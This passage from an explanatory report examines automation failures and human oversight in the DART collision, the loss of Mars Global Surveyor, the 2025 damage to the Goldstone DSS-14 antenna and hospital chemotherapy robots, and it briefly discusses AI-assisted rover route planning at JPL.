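Staff losses give JPL a strong reason to want faster planning. Maimone and colleagues report that 25 members, or 53.2% of the team, left Robotic Operations between September 2024 and December 2025, and that JPL could replace only 40% of them because of budget cuts. Those figures imply that the team shrank from about 47 people to about 32. Nine people left because of layoffs or budget cuts, seven went to other companies, and four left over a change in remote-work rules. The others went back to school or moved to different jobs at JPL. None of these reasons involves AI, and nearly all of the period came before the December test.

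Anthropic suggests that AI planning would also save time on training, but Bainbridge's work suggests otherwise. A person who has drawn hundreds of routes can see that a corridor between two sand ripples needs closer waypoints, but someone who has only approved Claude's routes may not. JPL could reduce this risk by having every planner regularly write drives by hand, much as Bainbridge proposed for plant operators.

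JPL does not appear to have announced another AI-planned drive since December 2025. In October 2026, Verma said in *Tracks Along the Longest Drive on Another World* that the team was still exploring the use of generative AI to guide AutoNav. That month Perseverance broke the record for distance driven on another world, with 45.22 kilometres. In Universe Today's *The Perseverance Rover Reaches Another Milestone*, Mark Maimone, a senior member of the operations team, credits the rover's ability to choose its own path, which AutoNav provides.

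*Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty* (2026) describes a different division of labour. A conventional planner computes a lunar rover's route, and a language model explains it to people who do not know how the planner works. The language model does not produce the rover's commands. Reviewers would still have to check the explanation against the map, because a convincing explanation of a bad route could make them more likely to approve it.

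## DART and Mars Global Surveyor: no ground control and a wrong command

JPL's engineers cannot steer Perseverance live, but they can send it new commands after each drive. DART (Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology), a satellite NASA launched in April 2005, could not receive commands at all. It was supposed to approach another satellite without help, but collided with it. (The later DART mission that struck an asteroid is unrelated.) In November 2006 NASA lost Mars Global Surveyor, an orbiter that had worked for ten years, after engineers wrote a setting to the wrong place in its memory. Both spacecraft relied on conventional automation.

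### The plan for DART

Orbital Sciences built DART for NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. DART's target was MUBLCOM, an experimental military communications satellite from 1999. MUBLCOM carried reflectors for DART's close-range sensor and would not manoeuvre.

Astronauts had piloted NASA's earlier spacecraft rendezvous. NASA's mission press kit, *Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology* (2005), describes DART's "mission manager" software as "the replacement for the human or ground control used in the past". It also ranks such software in three levels. A scripted system follows a fixed list, an automated one can replan using rules that programmers wrote in advance, and an autonomous one goes beyond such rules. DART was at the automated level, despite having "autonomous" in its name.

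The mission was to last about 24 hours. DART would first climb to a point 40 kilometres behind the MUBLCOM satellite and 7.5 kilometres below it. It would then approach to 3 kilometres behind and then 1 kilometre, holding for five minutes at each distance, before continuing to 200 metres. Later it would come within 5 metres, back away, rehearse a collision-avoidance manoeuvre and fly around the satellite. Finally it would burn off its fuel and move to an orbit from which it would fall within 25 years.

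At long range, DART located MUBLCOM by comparing GPS positions from the two spacecraft. At close range, it used a sensor that bounced laser light off MUBLCOM's reflectors. Between 500 and 200 metres, the sensor would give only MUBLCOM's direction, and within 200 metres it would give its distance as well. The software would make that switch when DART flew through an imaginary sphere 200 metres behind MUBLCOM.

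### How DART lost track of the distance

Like most spacecraft, DART continuously estimated its position and speed and compared the estimates with sensor measurements. If the two differed too much, the software reset itself, discarding the estimate and starting again from the main GPS receiver. According to NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results*, that receiver's velocity reading was wrong by about 0.6 metres per second. Uncorrected, that error adds up to 108 metres in three minutes. Each new estimate therefore began to drift at once, and the software reset itself about every three minutes throughout the mission.

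The software should have corrected the drift, but a setting called the gain was too low. In simplified form, each update works like this:

new estimate = prediction + gain × (measurement − prediction)

With a low gain, the software relies mostly on its own prediction. Suppose it updates the position once a second and never corrects the velocity error of 0.6 metres per second. The position error then settles at 0.6 × (1 − gain) / gain, which is about 5 metres for an invented gain of 0.1 and about 59 metres for one of 0.01. If the limit for a reset were 30 metres, only the system with the lower gain would reset, and it would do so repeatedly. DART's real calculations were more complicated, but the investigation board found that the original, higher gain would have ended the cycle.

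Engineers had lowered the gain shortly before launch, after they corrected a missing unit conversion in a simulation and the lower gain seemed to improve the simulated approach. Nobody tested the change properly on the flight hardware and software. The simulator also assumed that the GPS receiver measured velocity perfectly. An earlier change had made the reset use the receiver's velocity, but most of the team thought the software ignored that measurement, so nobody corrected the known error in it. The thousands of simulated scenarios mentioned in the press kit could not have revealed this fault if they all assumed a perfect receiver.

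DART steered with continual small thruster firings, so it kept using nitrogen to correct errors that did not exist. It also passed less than 2 metres outside the sphere where its laser sensor should have started measuring distance. The sphere's 6.3-metre radius was very small for this navigation system, since a velocity error of 0.6 metres per second produces a position error of 6.3 metres in under 11 seconds.

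DART now had an accurate direction to MUBLCOM but a wrong distance, so it flew straight at the satellite. Its collision-avoidance routine started 1 minute 23 seconds before impact but used the same faulty navigation data. When DART hit MUBLCOM at 1.5 metres per second, its software calculated that it was backing away from the satellite at a distance of 130 metres.

The collision came less than 11 hours into the mission. DART's software calculated 3 minutes 49 seconds later that its nitrogen was almost gone, and the spacecraft began to retire. The software had overestimated gas use, and about 30% of the nitrogen remained, which the board calculated would have lasted only minutes more. MUBLCOM survived, restarted itself and resumed operating in a higher orbit. FlightGlobal reported that the collision had changed its orbit by 5.5 to 9.5 kilometres.

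### What DART's controllers saw

Controllers at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California noticed something odd about DART's navigation before it began its final approach. When it left the point 40 kilometres behind MUBLCOM, they saw that it was using far more fuel than planned and realised that the mission would probably end early. They could not intervene. According to NASA's overview, DART had no means of receiving commands because its designers considered this consistent with a demonstration of autonomy.

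Controllers also didn't know that the spacecraft had collided. Astronomy's *DART mission ends early* (2005) reported three days after launch that DART had come within 90 metres of its target and then begun to retire. The mission manager, Jim Snoddy, blamed the early end on fuel use. By the definitions used earlier, DART had no human in the loop or on the loop, because people received its telemetry but could not intervene.

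### A wrong address in Mars Global Surveyor's memory

Mars Global Surveyor had plenty of human control. JPL managed the mission, and Lockheed Martin operated the spacecraft from Denver. By late 2006 the orbiter had worked at Mars more than four times as long as NASA first planned.

NASA's *Mars Global Surveyor (MGS) Spacecraft Loss of Contact* (2007), the preliminary report of an internal review board, traces the loss to an attempt to correct a harmless discrepancy. The orbiter had a control system and a spare, and both stored the direction in which to point the main antenna in an emergency. In September 2005 operators updated the two copies at different times and entered the number with slightly different precision. A later memory readout revealed the difference, and the team decided to make the copies match.

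In June 2006 the team sent the correction to the wrong memory addresses, overwriting two unrelated settings. This disabled the limits that kept the solar arrays from turning too far and corrupted the direction the antenna would point in an emergency. The orbiter operated normally for five months because its daily work depended on neither setting.

On 2 November engineers commanded the orbiter to turn its solar arrays away from the Sun to control their temperature. No limits were in force, so one array drove against its mechanical stop. At the start of a routine 13-minute contact, the orbiter reported many alarms, including one for a stuck array, but also reported that it had switched to a spare drive controller and that the array was now turning freely. Nothing in the data indicated immediate danger, and the operators called in the engineers they needed.

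About two hours later, at the next scheduled contact, the main receivers picked up no signal. The team repeatedly sent commands without success and declared an emergency on 4 November. During the following week, engineers discovered that other radio equipment on Earth, running a scheduled science observation, had recorded a faint signal from the orbiter within hours of the first alarms. Two other Mars orbiters searched for the lost orbiter from 14 November and found nothing. NASA stopped trying to recover it on 28 January 2007.

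### How a safe state became unsafe

After fault protection responds to a fault, it has to keep the spacecraft safe until people can help. A safe state usually requires enough sunlight for power, a tolerable temperature and an antenna pointed at Earth. To reach that state, the software relies on stored settings, such as how far a part may turn and where Earth is, and on its programmers' assumptions about what each sensor reading means.

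In Mars Global Surveyor's case, the fault protection ran largely as written, but it acted on wrong settings and wrong assumptions.

| What the software registered | How the software interpreted it | Likely real cause | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A solar array stopped moving | The array's pivot had stuck | The array had hit its mechanical stop | Turn the orbiter to its emergency orientation |
| A battery was too hot | The battery had too much charge | The new orientation left it in direct sunlight | Stop charging it early on every orbit |
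| The orbiter needed to contact Earth | The stored antenna direction was correct | The June command had corrupted it | Point the antenna away from Earth |

The second battery continued to charge, but it could not support the whole spacecraft. Mars Global Surveyor used more energy on each orbit than it replaced, and it probably ran out of power within 12 hours, or five to six orbits.

The antenna error mattered as much as the heat because, with a working link, controllers might have seen the battery temperature rise and turned the orbiter in time. After losing communication, they could send commands but could not see what was happening, the reverse of the DART controllers' problem.

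The first steps of this account are better established than the last. A Lockheed Martin engineer identified the June command as the likely cause, and the alarms on 2 November fit that explanation. But the orbiter never sent data about the overheated battery, so engineers had to reconstruct what happened to it. The board used "likely" for the cause and "probably" for when the batteries ran out.

Like the flat battery in the Deepwater Horizon's blowout preventer, the wrong settings did not show up in normal operation. A functional test would have meant putting a working spacecraft into its emergency mode far from help, which carries some risk. The team had found the harmless mismatch by reading out the memory. A second full readout after the June correction, compared with a copy of the intended contents, would have been easier than a functional test and would probably have exposed the serious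 mistake.

This check would not have fixed the emergency orientation. According to NASA JPL's *Report Reveals Likely Causes of Mars Spacecraft Loss*, the safety response did not include making sure the orientation was thermally safe. The board recommended that other missions check their emergency modes for the same risk.

Mars Observer, an earlier orbiter, may also have responded inappropriately to a fault. NASA's *Mars Observer Inappropriate Fault Protection Response Following Contingency Mode Entry* (1994) discusses simulations of a propellant leak, one suspected cause of the spacecraft's loss.

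Safeguards are more reliable when they don't depend on the system that may have failed. *Lessons from Mistakes* compares two spacecraft whose thrusters fired out of control after a computer crash. On Clementine, the program that should have cut off the thrusters ran on the computer that had frozen, and the spacecraft lost all its fuel. The engineers of a later mission, NEAR, built the cut-off into separate wiring. NEAR's thrusters fired thousands of times after a similar crash, but the cut-off stopped each firing immediately and the spacecraft survived. DART's collision avoidance had the same weakness as Clementine's cut-off because it depended on the faulty navigation data.

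### What the two boards said about people

NASA set up both boards, and Scott Croomes, who led the DART investigation, worked at the NASA centre that had managed the project. Even so, both boards criticised NASA. Their findings on people and procedures compare as follows.

| | DART | Mars Global Surveyor |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews | Orbital Sciences' reviews missed the undersized sphere; NASA managers told their own oversight team not to examine raw test data | The team followed its procedures, but these could not catch the errors; the board wanted periodic reviews of stored settings |
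| Testing | Nobody adequately tested the late change to the gain | The board asked other missions to assess their emergency modes for overheating |
| Staffing and schedule | Managers kept to the launch date at the expense of testing | NASA had cut staff and budget as it extended the mission |
| Expertise | The designers lacked experience and rejected expert advice | Training was excellent for some jobs but uneven across the team; nobody had assessed the risk from staff turnover |

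Malik (2006), in *A Wealth of Errors Led to DART Spacecraft’s Failure, Chief Investigator Says*, quotes Croomes as saying that the outcome could have been different if DART's designers had "heeded the advice of their paid experts". They had rejected the advice because they thought the changes were too risky. Such caution can be reasonable late in a project, but the same team accepted an untested change to the gain.

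The DART board also found that engineers had analysed what would happen if a navigation component failed completely, but not if it worked badly. DART's receiver kept working but supplied a plausible velocity with a small error. The written requirements allowed errors of up to 2 metres per second, but the design could not cope with this one, which was less than half that size.

Some of DART's software came from the Pegasus rocket that launched it. Its timed list of commands suited a rocket that climbs for ten minutes, but it could not adapt when DART's approach went wrong. NASA had already drawn a similar lesson from Mars Observer, whose fault-management software included methods that were taken from military weather satellites and not fully understood. NASA recommended that projects review inherited designs against the new mission's needs.

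The two boards largely agreed on reviews, but their evidence on money and staff differs in strength. The DART board named schedule pressure as the root cause of the missing test. It also recommended that NASA stop using contracts like DART's, which left most design decisions to the contractor, for anything beyond the early design of important missions. NASA headquarters rejected that recommendation, arguing that such contracts work if managers are rigorous and outside experts review the concept. The board's criticism seems fair for DART, because NASA had chosen it as a cheap, risky experiment with a proposed cost of $47 million, then let it become a $110 million showcase without increasing oversight to match.

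The Mars Global Surveyor board found no direct evidence that staff cuts had caused the loss, though it thought such cuts can increase risk. More people would have helped only if the procedures had given one of them the job of checking the address. The team had also made a serious command error before the cuts, nine years before someone sent the antenna correction to the wrong address. NASA's *Mars Global Surveyor (MGS) Aerobraking Extra Burn Anomaly (1997)* (1998) describes how engineers installed new ground software a day early without properly reviewing the effects, and the orbiter repeated an engine burn. The recommended remedy included making sure commands matched the layout of the orbiter's memory.

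After the loss, the board proposed more thorough reviews of all "non-routine changes to stored data". This wording leaves a gap, because a later NASA summary, also called *Mars Global Surveyor (MGS) Spacecraft Loss of Contact* (2007), describes the fatal upload as a routine command. A team that considers a memory correction routine could skip the stricter review. A safer rule would cover every command that writes directly to memory, including routine ones. A second person would look up the address independently, and someone would run the command on a simulator, as JPL did with Claude's rover routes, to check which settings changed.

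### Whether a person could have saved DART

A person with a radio link might have been enough to prevent DART's collision. The controllers had about three hours between the start of the close approach and the collision, and they already knew that something was wrong. The plan also included five-minute holds at 3 kilometres and 1 kilometre, and NASA could have required DART to wait at either one for a person's approval before moving closer. The retirement routine worked minutes after the collision, so it would probably have worked if someone had ordered it earlier.

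A person could therefore probably have prevented the collision if they had given the order early. But NASA had spent $110 million to see DART fly close to another satellite, so a controller who expected the fuel to run out might well have let it continue in the hope of collecting some data first. A limit agreed before launch, such as a maximum fuel use at the 3-kilometre hold, would have made it easier to give the order to retire.

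Waiting until the last minutes would probably have been too late. DART's own data put it at a safe distance from MUBLCOM and moving away, and controllers had no separate measurement of the distance. A supervisor who relied on that data could have watched the whole approach and seen no reason to stop it. They might even have ordered DART forward to close a gap that did not exist.

Rescuing the mission would have been much harder than preventing the collision. Restoring the original gain, a single setting, might have stopped the resets. But the controllers would first have had to identify the gain as the problem during a 24-hour flight, with a simulator that could not reproduce the fault, and the board took four and a half months to identify it. An early retirement would have protected MUBLCOM but achieved none of the 14 goals for close-range flight. DART's actual flight also achieved none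 of them.

The board's public overview does not list the missing radio link among the causes. It recommends that future spacecraft of this kind carry a collision sensor completely independent of the main navigation sensors. Such a sensor would have helped DART in the final minutes, when a person could not have, and would also give a supervisor reliable data to monitor.

There is still a good case for a command link, even though operators can send a wrong command over it, as they did with Mars Global Surveyor. Those operators could write to any memory they could address, including parts they did not mean to change. DART's controllers needed far less access. A receiver that accepted only orders to hold position or retire would have let them prevent the collision, and a mistaken order could not easily have done anything worse than end the mission early.

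## The damaged deep-space antenna at Goldstone

JPL's commands to Perseverance leave Earth through the Deep Space Network, the large dish antennas NASA uses to communicate with distant spacecraft. On 16 September 2025, the largest dish at Goldstone, in California's Mojave Desert, turned too far and damaged its own cables and hoses. Conventional automation controlled the antenna. Maintainers could drive to it, unlike a blowout preventer or a Mars orbiter, but nobody had detected that its last-resort safeguard had stopped working.

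In June, NASA (2026) released a summary of its investigation board's findings and a redacted version of the report. The report identifies six critical events, but the public version redacts nearly all their details, according to Foust (2026) in *Deep Space Network antenna mishap blamed on poor training and procedures*. Outsiders therefore know the order of the main steps but few technical details.

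### Why the antenna cannot keep turning

The antenna, officially Deep Space Station 14 (DSS-14), entered service in 1966 with a 64-metre dish, which engineers later enlarged to 70 metres. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory's *The NASA/JPL 64-Meter-Diameter Antenna at Goldstone, California* (1974) explains that after the first one succeeded, NASA built two more 64-metre stations, in Spain and Australia. The three sites are about 120 degrees of longitude apart, so as the Earth turns, a spacecraft that drops out of one site's view comes into another's.

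Most of the network's other dishes are 34 metres wide. A 70-metre dish has about 4.2 times the area, so it collects much more of a faint signal. NASA uses the 70-metre dishes for spacecraft as distant as the two Voyagers. DSS-14 also works as a radar, bouncing signals off planets and asteroids.

The dish turns on a fixed base to follow a spacecraft across the sky. Power cables, data lines and hoses run from the base to the turning part through an assembly called the cable wrap, and they can twist only a limited amount. *Antenna Positioning* (Slobin, 2010), part of the network's design handbook, therefore gives the cable wrap's centre and range of travel as well as the directions in which an antenna can point.

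An antenna that can turn more than a full circle may face the same way with its cables twisted by different amounts. Suppose, with invented figures, that the cables hang straight when the dish faces north and let it turn 270° either way. The dish can face west by turning 90° anticlockwise, which leaves slack, or 270° clockwise, which takes it to its limit. A compass reading would be the same in both cases, so the control system needs a record of how far the antenna has turned from the position where its cables hang straight. A wrong record can be dangerous even when the dish is pointing where it should.

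NASA's summary mentions software and hardware safeguards, with a hydraulic limit system as the final mechanical protection. On large machines, the hardware usually includes limit switches, which cut the drive when a moving part trips them. NASA has not described DSS-14's switches or explained how its hydraulic limit stops the dish. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory's 1974 report lists a hydraulic assembly in the system that moves the antenna, so the limit probably acts on the drive itself and would work even if the software were wrong.

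| Protection | Its job | Its condition on 16 September |
|---|---|---|
| Control software | Keep count of the rotation and stop the antenna within its range | It had the wrong rotation state, and operators had inadvertently bypassed some of its safeguards |
| Hardware safeguards | Stop the antenna if the software doesn't | Operators had inadvertently bypassed some of them |
| Hydraulic limit | Stop the antenna if everything else fails | Damage from an earlier incident had disabled it |

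### What happened on 15 and 16 September

On 15 September, during a communications session with the Jupiter orbiter Juno, an electrical fault at the antenna caused the control system to misreport how far the dish had rotated. Staff began maintenance and troubleshooting, but nobody noticed that the reported rotation was wrong.

On 16 September the antenna was tracking Juno again when it repeatedly hit its rotation limits and stopped. While trying to find out why, operators unknowingly bypassed software and hardware safeguards. The dish then turned past its limits.

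The cables and hoses stretched and broke, including the water lines for the fire-suppression system. More than 750,000 litres of water, mixed with glycol, flooded the antenna's base. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory's first public statement, quoted in SlashGear's *Crucial NASA Antenna Damaged With No Timeline For Repairs*, gave no volume and described the flooding as "quickly mitigated".

When operators saw the water, they ordered the antenna to its stow position, where it normally parks, as a precaution. This turned it further past the limit and caused more damage. Nobody was injured, but We Report Space's *NASA's Most Powerful Antenna Is Offline After a Preventable Accident*, an AI-assisted article about the board's report, says that four employees walked through the flooded structure before anyone shut off the electricity.

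The invented antenna from earlier shows how an order to park could do this. Suppose the dish has turned 280° clockwise, 10° past its limit, but the software has missed a full turn and records the position as 80° anticlockwise, which is the same compass direction. If ordered to return to north, the software would turn the dish another 80° clockwise, leaving a full 360° twist in the cables. It should instead turn the dish 280° anticlockwise. NASA has not confirmed that DSS-14 went wrong this way. It says only that the order to park made things worse because the antenna had already passed its limits.

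Stowing an antenna is usually the safe choice, as surfacing is for an AUV in open water. Here it would have been safest to leave the dish where it was and cut power to its drive. Someone watching the water rise might not think of that unless it was part of a procedure, particularly if the screen showed a normal rotation.

The sources disagree about when the safeguards failed. NASA's summary says operators bypassed them while investigating the limit stops, which means it happened on 16 September. We Report Space says maintenance work on the emergency-stop system on 15 September compromised several safety systems. Both accounts may be true, since people could have disabled one safeguard on each day. NASA's account is more reliable where the two conflict, but only the hidden parts of the report could settle the question.

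### Stops that looked like faults

The repeated stops were the best warning the operators had, but according to We Report Space, they kept recovering the antenna by hand without fully understanding why the limits were triggering. A limit stop can mean that the antenna has turned too far or that the stop itself is faulty. The reported rotation was wrong, so an operator who trusted it could easily have taken a genuine stop for a false one. The officer on the Manawanui made a similar mistake when he took a working autopilot for a broken thruster.

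Unlike the crews of most remote machines, the operators could presumably have sent somebody to the base of the antenna to compare the twist in the cables with the rotation on the screen. That would have taken time out of the session with Juno, and they would have needed a reason to doubt the screen.

Troubleshooters often have a good reason to bypass a limit. When an antenna reaches one, the safeguard blocks the drive, and somebody has to override it to move the antenna back. A poorly designed override can also let the antenna move further in the wrong direction. NASA has not said which overrides the operators used at Goldstone, or whether they used any of this kind. On any machine, such work would be safer if the override allowed movement only away from the limit, as measured by a sensor that does not rely on the control system's record of the rotation. The override could also expire after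 a few minutes, so that nobody has to remember to turn the protection back on.

A rule for staff would also help. For example, after a second unexplained stop, the operator would have to leave the antenna alone until a supervisor who was not involved in the troubleshooting had agreed on the cause. The board reached a similar conclusion, quoted by Foust, that the damage would probably not have happened if staff had shown "more willingness to leave the antenna in a failed state". This is easier to see in hindsight, but an operator who found the stops puzzling had enough information to leave the antenna stopped, even without diagnosing the electrical fault.

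### How the last safeguard came to be dead

The hydraulic limit should have kept this a minor incident, but it failed because an earlier, undocumented incident had damaged it. NASA says the system had not been adequately tested for "an undetermined period of time". The public does not know when the earlier incident happened, what it involved, or whether anyone at Goldstone knew it had damaged the limit.

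A written record of the incident could have protected the antenna by letting a maintainer inspect and repair the limit. A functional test would have found the damage even without a record. The earlier arithmetic for untested safeguards doesn't cover a safeguard damaged on a particular day, so maintainers also need to test safeguards after any event that could have harmed them.

The finding of "undetermined" is itself serious, because it means the board could not establish when anyone had last tested the system properly. The word "adequately" leaves open whether people had done lesser checks since then, but such checks can be misleading, as the weekly tests of the Deepwater Horizon's blowout preventer were.

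To test a hydraulic limit, maintainers have to deliberately drive a very heavy dish to the end of its range with the other safeguards bypassed, which is much the same situation that caused the damage. They would need to do it slowly, with someone watching the cables. The test also takes the antenna away from its missions. In *NASA Antenna Gets Its Bearings*, a Jet Propulsion Laboratory video about an earlier replacement of the antenna's main bearing, a speaker says that "less maintenance time means more tracking time".

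The accident took DSS-14 out of service a little over 300 days before a shutdown for upgrades that NASA had planned for August 2026. If a full test of the hydraulic limit took one day a year, it would save antenna time in the long run even if it prevented only one such accident in 300 years. The difficulty is that this month's schedule shows the day lost to testing but not the accident the test prevents.

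### Personal heroics

The board criticized working practices in more detail than it publicly described the machinery. According to Foust, the root causes included staff without proper training, inadequate procedures, and a site that relied too much on "undocumented behaviors and institutional knowledge". NASA also lists gaps in the antenna's control logic, which, according to We Report Space, left operators without a clear understanding of its state.

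Undocumented knowledge works well enough while the people who have it are present and the machine behaves as usual. An experienced technician may know that a certain reading is unreliable after a power fault, but a colleague on the next shift can't look that up. Such knowledge is also hard to check, because reviewers can't examine a habit they don't know about. With a written procedure, they can compare each step with the antenna's design and find one that disables a safeguard.

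The board used "personal heroics" to mean a readiness to do whatever it took to keep the antenna running. Foust reports that, as a result, people did tasks they were not qualified for, worked long hours until they were tired, and skipped tests they thought would delay the antenna's return to service. NASA attributes this to a workplace culture that pressed operators to work as fast as possible.

This blurred the line between operators and maintainers. An operator who can get a stopped antenna moving again without waiting for a specialist saves time, usually without causing harm. But a specialist is more likely to know what else a troubleshooting step switches off. Greg Heckler, a deputy manager in the NASA programme that oversees the network, told a meeting of scientists in June 2026 that the investigation had found some unclear roles and responsibilities. According to We Report Space, the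 board's recommendations included restoring supervisors' authority over technical staff on the site, which implies that supervisors had lost some of it.

NASA names human error, software weaknesses and the undetected hydraulic failure as the main causes. Gizmodo's headline, *Human Error Caused a $4.1 Million Mishap at NASA’s Deep Space Network*, is accurate but mentions only the first. When the operators made their worst decisions, their screens showed false information and they had no working protection. Managers had rewarded people for getting the antenna back quickly, so they could hardly expect them to stop and think when it mattered.

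### Why Goldstone and not the other sites

The board reviewed documents and operating logs from all three sites and concluded that the culture at Goldstone was not present in Spain or Australia. NASA's explanation is that staff at those two sites follow their roles and responsibilities more consistently. This describes the difference but doesn't show whether it came from better managers, more staff, clearer contracts or older habits of discipline.

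Heavy demand probably added to the pressure at Goldstone, but it can't be the whole explanation, because all three sites share the work of one overbooked network. In 2021 the network's manager, Brad Arnold, warned that new antennas could not keep up with demand and that missions should expect less time. NASA's inspector general found in 2023 that demand exceeded supply by as much as 40% at times, according to Space Daily's *More than 40 spacecraft rely on NASA’s three Deep Space Network complexes* (2026). At that level, missions receive on average about 71% of the hours they request. Gizmodo adds that the inspector general expected the excess to reach 50% by the 2030s.

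With demand like this, some mission loses data whenever an antenna stops. Some of the loss is avoidable because many spacecraft can store observations and send them later, but others need contact at a particular time. An operator who knows which kind of session is under way can better judge whether to prolong a stop. For a session that can wait, the schedulers could tell the operator in advance that nobody will object if the antenna stays down.

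NASA's summary gives no staffing figures, so it is hard to tell whether people at Goldstone worked long hours because they were understaffed or because the culture encouraged it. NASA did promise to "rebuild core in-house capabilities", which suggests it thinks it has lost some. The remedy depends on the cause, since better training would do little for a crew that is too small, and more staff would not help if they learned the same habits.

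### Repairs and changes since

NASA estimates that repairs will cost between $4.1 million and $4.6 million, and will not have a final figure until it has assessed all the antenna's systems. We Report Space says that workers finished unwinding the antenna in November 2025, and that it needs 11 new hoses and replacements for at least 85 of its 114 power and data cables and all 56 rods that connect parts of the structure.

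NASA originally planned to return the antenna to service in May 2026 before shutting it down again in August for the upgrades. It now intends to keep DSS-14 offline until the upgrades are finished, which it expects by October 2028. The dish will then have been out of use for about three years, roughly two of which were already planned. Some of the equipment due for replacement is 40 to 50 years old, according to Behind the Black's *Update on NASA’s damaged Goldstone antenna*.

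NASA says that its other 13 antennas met all tracking needs after the accident. They also supported Artemis 2, which carried astronauts around the Moon in April 2026. Behind the Black had predicted that the flight would significantly reduce communications with other missions. Heckler said afterwards that it had gone much more smoothly than Artemis 1 in 2022, when science missions gave up hundreds of hours, and credited better coordination and scheduling. But he helps to run the programme, and its own assessment was still under way. NASA may also be counting only the time that schedulers granted, which is less than missions would like. Still, if the network could manage for months without its largest American dish, it could have done without it for an afternoon while someone checked the cables.

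The network gained a 34-metre dish at Goldstone, DSS-23, on 3 August 2026, after construction began in February 2020. The new dish has less than a quarter of DSS-14's area, so it can't replace DSS-14 for the faintest signals, but it can take over work that doesn't need a 70-metre antenna. Its designers put sensitive electronics in an underground room instead of on the moving dish, so maintainers can reach them more easily.

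The board's 20 recommendations cover training, procedures and repair of the hydraulic system, and include one for NASA to "incentivize technical rigor over personal heroics". NASA has accepted the report and says that teams at all three sites are already applying its lessons. Heckler's programme is also looking for similar behaviour across the rest of its network, including the separate one that serves spacecraft closer to Earth. This wider search is sensible because the board could compare only three sites, and a culture of skipping tests is hard to detect when people haven't kept records.

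Rigour is harder to reward than to recommend. Managers can easily count the hours an antenna spends tracking, and staff will notice if managers focus on that number. Managers could report overdue safety tests alongside tracking hours, and treat an antenna whose last-resort safeguard does not work as out of service even if it can still track. Under that rule, Goldstone would have lost some tracking time as soon as somebody found the undocumented damage, so the site would also need to protect people from blame when they report such damage.

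The redactions limit what anyone else can learn. NASA made them to protect proprietary and private information, which may justify removing names and some design details. But an engineer who maintains a large antenna elsewhere would want to know which troubleshooting steps disabled the safeguards and how the hydraulic limit had broken. NASA also doesn't say in its summary whether anyone has tested the hydraulic limits of the 70-metre antennas in Spain and Australia, which date from the same building programme as DSS-14 and are NASA's only antennas of that size until 2028.

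## Robots that prepare and dispense dangerous drugs

Pharmacy technicians work next to their robots, so they can inspect and repair them far more easily than engineers can inspect and repair a Mars rover or a blowout preventer. The difficulty is that a robot handling cancer drugs all day collects residue that somebody has to clean off, and many of these drugs can themselves cause cancer or harm an unborn child.

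Hospitals use two main kinds of robot. A compounding robot mixes a dose for a particular patient, usually by drawing a drug from a vial and injecting it into an infusion bag. A dispensing robot picks and packages ready-made medicines such as tablets. The robots described below are conventional automation.

### One dose from order to patient

In 2008, Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston began looking for a safer way to prepare the inpatient chemotherapy doses it made each day, about 30 in all, and bought a compounding robot. In *Automating Chemotherapy Preparation with Robotic Technology* (Pharmacy Purchasing & Products, 2010), Michael Cotugno, a director in the hospital's pharmacy, describes how the robot worked.

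Suppose a doctor there orders 1,000 milligrams of fluorouracil, a common cancer drug. A pharmacist checks the order, and the pharmacy's computer sends it to the robot. Cotugno's team wanted this direct link because pharmacists can make mistakes when they retype orders. The robot's operator, a technician, queues the dose according to when the patient needs it and loads the vials and the bag. To confirm that these are the right products, the robot scans their barcodes and compares their appearance with stored images.

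Fluorouracil usually comes as a solution of 50 milligrams per millilitre, so this dose is 20 millilitres. The robot weighs the vial before and after drawing up the drug, and the bag before and after injecting it. If a millilitre weighs 1.05 grams (an invented figure), the dose should weigh 21 grams. The hospital allowed an error of 5% either way, so the robot would accept any dose between 19.95 and 22.05 grams.

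This check depends on the stored density of each drug, and a wrong value would make the robot reject correct doses or pass incorrect ones. A supervisor spent about three months building the database, which started with five medications and grew to 24. Some manufacturers did not know the density of their own product or would not disclose it, so the hospital sent samples to a laboratory. Whenever a shortage forced the pharmacy to buy another brand, somebody had to add a new entry. The scale also cannot distinguish between drugs of similar density, so the robot needs the barcodes too.

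The technician then unloads the bag. In 2010, technicians still stuck the label on by hand. A pharmacist does the final verification. Pharmacists used to inspect the empty and part-used vials at this stage, but the robot had taken these out of sight, and many pharmacists were uneasy about signing for a dose they had not seen anyone make. The manufacturer therefore added a screen that shows how much drug the robot withdrew and injected, the expected and actual weights, and whether the dose passed.

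A pharmacist must still approve every dose before it leaves. But the vials were separate evidence of what had gone into the bag, whereas everything on the screen comes from the robot. If the robot's scale or database is wrong, the pharmacist sees numbers that are wrong but agree with each other.

Some of the staff distrusted the robot and looked for any excuse to prepare doses by hand. At the time it made about half of the hospital's chemotherapy, and the goal was 80%. It could not put two drugs in one bag or handle drugs that needed filtering, so technicians still had to mix those by hand. This at least kept them in practice in case the robot broke down, as Bainbridge recommended.

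### Who cleans and repairs the robot

When technicians mix chemotherapy by hand, they work in a ventilated cabinet and wear two pairs of gloves. A robot takes over the injecting, but people still load the vials, which can arrive from the manufacturer with drug residue on the outside, and remove the bags and the waste. They also clean the inside of the machine and reach into it when it jams.

Compounding robots shift exposure from the technician who mixes the drugs to the technician who cleans the robot and the engineer who repairs it. In some hospitals these may be the same few people on different days. Total exposure may well fall, but nobody has measured it properly. Shin, Koo and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Robotic Systems on Cytotoxic Drug Preparation*, reviewed 14 studies of these robots and warned that cleaning before and after a session could be hazardous to staff, but they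 had no measurements of that exposure. In one of the studies, from Belgium, 14 of 23 samples wiped from the inside of a robot contained drug residue, against 4 of 20 from the outside. An accidental spill may have made these figures higher than usual, but staff also have to clean up after spills.

The main US standard for this work is chapter 800 of the United States Pharmacopeia (USP), a body of quality standards for medicines. USP's *Hazardous Drugs* (2020) requires every organisation that handles these drugs to have a designated person trained for the role. This person in effect supervises the maintainers by writing the procedures, making sure staff are competent, overseeing the testing of the rooms and acting on the results.

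Staff must complete training before they handle hazardous drugs on their own, and must show that they have learned from it. The organisation must reassess them at least every 12 months and train them again before it introduces new equipment, such as a robot. People who only clean the areas where staff handle these drugs need training too.

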